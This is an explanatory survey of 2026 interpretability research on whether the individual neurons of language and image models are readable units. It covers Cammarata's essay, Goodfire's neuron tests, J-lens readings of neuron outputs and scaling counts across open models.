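Sparsity makes the models worse at predicting text. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both prediction and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, according to figures that Yan and colleagues cite from this work. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

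A sparse model's circuits also describe only that model. To learn about an existing model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The pair is trained to reproduce the existing model's output even when a run switches from one model to the other partway through. Each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's own activations. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model could still compute something differently from the existing model, as a transcoder can. Switching between the models at many points makes this less likely, because the two have to agree at each layer as well as at the output.

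## Reading the network's own neurons

Weight-sparse models have readable neurons because training leaves each neuron with few connections. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the neurons of ordinary language models are mostly readable too. If so, researchers can study a model directly, without first training an SAE or a transcoder to stand in for it.

Neurons have some advantages as units of analysis. A trained model has only one set of them, so the result doesn't depend on an SAE's random initialization, dictionary size or sparsity penalty. They also produce the model's real output, which leaves no reconstruction error to explain. However, critics of SAEs had cited raw neurons as an example of a description that is complete but divides the computation into the wrong parts. The dispute is therefore about whether individual neurons have distinct functions.

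Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had earlier found some evidence for this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used gradients to trace how neurons contribute to an answer, and found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs. About 100 neurons controlled whether a model matched its verbs to singular or plural subjects. Dunefsky and colleagues, however, needed many more neurons than transcoder latents to match GPT-2's performance on a task about years. The two studies used different tasks and chose neurons in different ways, so neither result settles the matter.

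### Rereading the early examples

The argument reached a wide audience in October 2026, when Cammarata claimed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence at OpenAI. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that contains the neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. On this reading, the neuron detects a single feature, and "cat" and "car" were just people's labels for the pictures.

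Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons and that later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

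The essay's best evidence concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. He kept the model's size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. It is hard to see why this would help a network of the same size if a shortage of neurons had forced it to pack unrelated things together.

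He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts but did not mix unrelated ones. For example, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

These results make superposition a poor explanation for InceptionV1's messy last layer, but they are weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 was trained to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen, so its last layer would be expected to match human concepts. A language model is trained to predict text, and many of the features useful for that may not match any concept people have named.

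### How a neuron acquires several uses

Cammarata's evidence on language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its neurons can have positive or negative values, which is common in current models. Each neuron reads the activation x along two directions, g and u, and computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, and the gate is open. The neuron's value is then about 5.7 if u · x is 2, and −5.7 if u · x is −2. If g · x is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, and the neuron's value stays close to zero. The neuron adds its value a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so positive and negative values add vectors in opposite directions. Cammarata therefore treats the two signs, which he calls poles, separately.

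He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Earlier figures were far lower. Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their one-layer model a score of 0, and an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

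Cammarata calls the process that produces the offshoots recursive generalization, an idea that first appeared in a 2021 paper he worked on. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something closely related, and from there to something else. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself", but each step from one to the other makes sense.

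In Cammarata's account of superposition, a network short of neurons would assign things to the same neuron because they seldom occur together. Many other combinations would have worked equally well, so knowing one of a neuron's uses would tell you almost nothing about the others. With recursive generalization, the uses should be related and should appear in a sensible order during training. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, they did seem to take on uses related to the ones they already had.

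A person or a language model that looks for long enough can find a chain of associations between most pairs of phrases. A useful control would mix in pairs of uses from different neurons and ask the same judge to connect each pair, without saying which pairs come from the same neuron. Tracking how a neuron develops during training gives better evidence than explaining its uses afterwards, because the intermediate steps in the chain have to appear at the right time.

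The 90% estimate also depends on choices that Cammarata discusses, such as how far to look into a neuron's weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Another choice is what to count as one job, for example whether related idioms in two languages are one job or two. The share also varies with a neuron's depth in the network.

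The tool can also err in the other direction. It reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but these were often cases where the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only earlier text. Cammarata examined small sets of neurons more closely and found that about 97% did not look like arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He included a number mainly because early reviewers wanted one, and he warns against treating it as precise.

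Why two uses share a neuron matters a great deal for understanding the network, because related uses give researchers a reason to study the neuron itself instead of trying to separate it into parts. It matters little for some other purposes, such as monitoring. An alarm triggered by the "iy" neuron would go off for both the letters and the phrase, whether they share the neuron through generalization or by chance.

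### Messy neurons without superposition

The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which researchers often confuse. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. Suppose one feature sets a pair of neurons to the values (2, 1) and another sets them to (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, so they would look polysemantic even though there are as many neurons as features.

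Superposition can occur even when every neuron has a single function. A feed-forward layer typically has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons write must overlap. Cammarata's evidence about neurons is compatible with this overlap.

Because of the overlap, even a perfect set of neurons would have interference weights, the unhelpful connections that Turner and colleagues found in their tiny model. Someone who understood every neuron but read the connections between them straight from the weights would still find many misleading ones. Turner and colleagues themselves hold the standard view that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context.

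The essay also doesn't show that superposition never affects neurons. Networks can learn to use each neuron for several functions, as did the small network that Braun and colleagues decomposed, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Cammarata disputes how much this happens in trained image and language models, and his evidence on that question is an informal audit.

The same news summary reports mixed reactions from other researchers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped develop BatchTopK SAEs and test transcoders, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and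 objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Another researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far.

### Goodfire's tests

A more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November, with Cammarata among its five authors. It tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

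To find out how many neurons matter for each token, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, leaving 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer. This raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later computation came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Even a small rise in loss, such as this 2.9%, can represent a lot of training. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of 4.8% took the model back to the level it had reached after 27% of its training. The same rise in Qwen could correspond to a quite different amount of training. Keeping 320 neurons per layer is also less sparse than a typical SAE or transcoder, which might use 32 to 200 latents. On the other hand, Tigges and colleagues removed activations from every layer at once, while most tests of SAEs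 replace a single activation.

To learn what each neuron does, they then took many of its strong activations and traced which earlier neurons caused the activation and which later neurons used the result. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with far more causal influence than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

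This comes closer to testing for computational features than a list of activating texts does, because it accounts for what later neurons do with the value. Whether two texts belong to the same mode depends on how the model handles them, which may not match how similar they look.

Language-model agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways:

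- In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In the simulation test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's value on each token. The researchers removed the neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put the estimated values in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best.
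- In the synthesis test, a model wrote new text from the description. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is fairly easy. "Places in America" would be a poor description of the Colorado neuron, but it would still separate most passages about Colorado from random ones. Separating them from passages about Utah and Wyoming would be a harder test.

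The simulation test is more demanding, because it counts errors only as far as they affect the model's predictions. The 73% is measured against the best possible replacement for a neuron, which may not repair all the damage from removing it. If removing a neuron does 10 units of damage and the best replacement would repair 8, a score of 73% means the simulation repaired 5.8 units, or 58% of the damage. The test also covers only strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe.

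These scores alone don't show that neurons are special, because other directions in the same space might score just as well. The nearly random directions of Korznikov and colleagues did so on several SAE benchmarks. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. A random direction adds up the values of many neurons in arbitrary proportions. If neurons are the right units, its strong activations should come from many neurons with different functions, so it should have more modes than a neuron does, and they should be harder to describe. If it had as few modes as a neuron, the method would be finding order in any direction. The case for neurons therefore depends more on the size of the gap between neurons and random directions than on any of the scores alone.

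Randomly initialised networks would make another good control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of such networks. Their title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Regions of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the standard statistical tests were not corrected for the number of regions tested. An agent that tries many explanations for each of a model's neurons could likewise accept one that fits only by chance, unless it checks the best one on new data.

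### What neurons write

Most descriptions of a neuron summarise the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at the vector w that the neuron writes. Their study came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program.

One neuron near the end of Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the model's prediction, although it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Cammarata's Titanic neuron, which predicts "boat", is a similar case.

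To read a vector in this way, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It takes the slopes that measure how a small change at one layer affects the model's output and averages them over many positions in text. Applying this average to a neuron's vector gives the words the vector tends to promote. Shone and Dunlap then tested these readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

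They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare. Changing what the model recalls about a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% depends on what the J-lens can detect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues designed it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they argue that a much larger volume of automatic processing underlies these concepts. If a neuron promotes "John" and also contributes to a calculation that no word describes, the lens may show only "John". The lens is also noisy. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic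 reported that some text positions contribute slopes that corrupt the average, and described a version that mostly leaves them out.

An average can also hide variation. Hoang and colleagues found that switching off the same SAE latent has different effects in different contexts, and a neuron's effect on later layers could vary just as much.

Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their descriptions, strongest examples and J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to a model's activations steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

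This is a good result for a method that needs no labels or extra training. However, successful steering is weak evidence that the neurons are variables the model itself uses, just as it is for SAE latents.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's sparsity figures all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It set the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. The share of neurons kept fell as model size increased in all four families of dense models (those without experts). In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

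The number of neurons still rose, because the larger models have so many more of them:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Which trend matters depends on the task. A falling share supports the claim that neurons specialise more as models grow. But explaining everything behind one token in the largest Gemma model would mean describing 286,000 neurons, so the explanation would be long even if each description were short. Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer, as the 100 or so neurons for subject–verb agreement suggest.

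The study also questions how Goodfire counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% is enough to stay within the same loss.

Routing may make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard clustering method. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The study did not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert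 depends much less on the token. The objection also does not apply to Cammarata's 90% figure, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model and has no router. A separate study by inneratom-ai will test that figure.

### Human expectations in the descriptions

Reading neurons avoids the assumptions built into an SAE's training, but people and language models still decide whether a neuron represents a single concept. They may accept a loose association as one concept, or fail to recognize a real one. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The examples that activate it would seem unrelated to the researcher, although the model is using one precise variable.

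An SAE may never learn a latent for an unfamiliar variable, and nobody would notice that it was missing. With neurons, researchers can count the ones they can't explain, such as Cammarata's 2% to 4%. A neuron with a plausible but wrong description is harder to detect. Goodfire's simulation test would expose many of these errors, because a wrong description should give poor estimates of the neuron's value.

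Such tests cover only the kinds of text they include. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that success on ordinary documents reveals little, because interpretability is supposed to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The essay suggests testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. For instance, a researcher could generate a random environment, give the model a list of recent observations from it, and ask for the next one. Knowing that a neuron is labelled "Colorado" would not help explain the model's answer.

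The same essay proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Many neuron descriptions would probably not meet this standard. For example, anyone who reads a passage about Denver already expects the model to represent Colorado. The John neuron does better because its output reveals something about the computation that isn't obvious from either prompt.

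### Variables spread over several neurons

A neuron can be easy to describe but represent only part of what the model computes. In the layer that squares a number, each of the ten neurons has a clear description, such as "active when x is above 3". Their values are predictable, and each does one thing. But no single neuron represents x², the only quantity the rest of the model uses.

Shone and Dunlap's approach would help here. All ten neurons write along the same direction, so comparing their outputs would show that they contribute to one quantity. Discovering that the contributions add up to a square would still take some work. The network with 100 functions and 50 neurons is harder, because each neuron reads and writes a mixture, and the functions become visible only in combinations of neurons.

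Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their project could have failed if single neurons rarely played identifiable roles and the meaningful units were groups of neurons, directions or curved surfaces. They take their results as evidence against this, but finding that most neurons have an identifiable role does not rule out larger units made from them. For example, Mistral 7B uses the weekday circle as a variable. If individual neurons each responded to part of the week, a researcher could describe every one accurately and still miss the circle.

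The neurons in these studies are also all in feed-forward layers, so the results don't cover attention. Attention heads are not an obvious substitute for neurons, because most of the attention pieces that VPD found are spread across several heads.

Cammarata accepts that researchers do not yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. They could investigate this by using Goodfire's circuit-tracing method to look for neurons that always act together on the same later neurons, since such a group might form a larger unit. They could then change the group all at once and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted, as it did in the weekday experiment.
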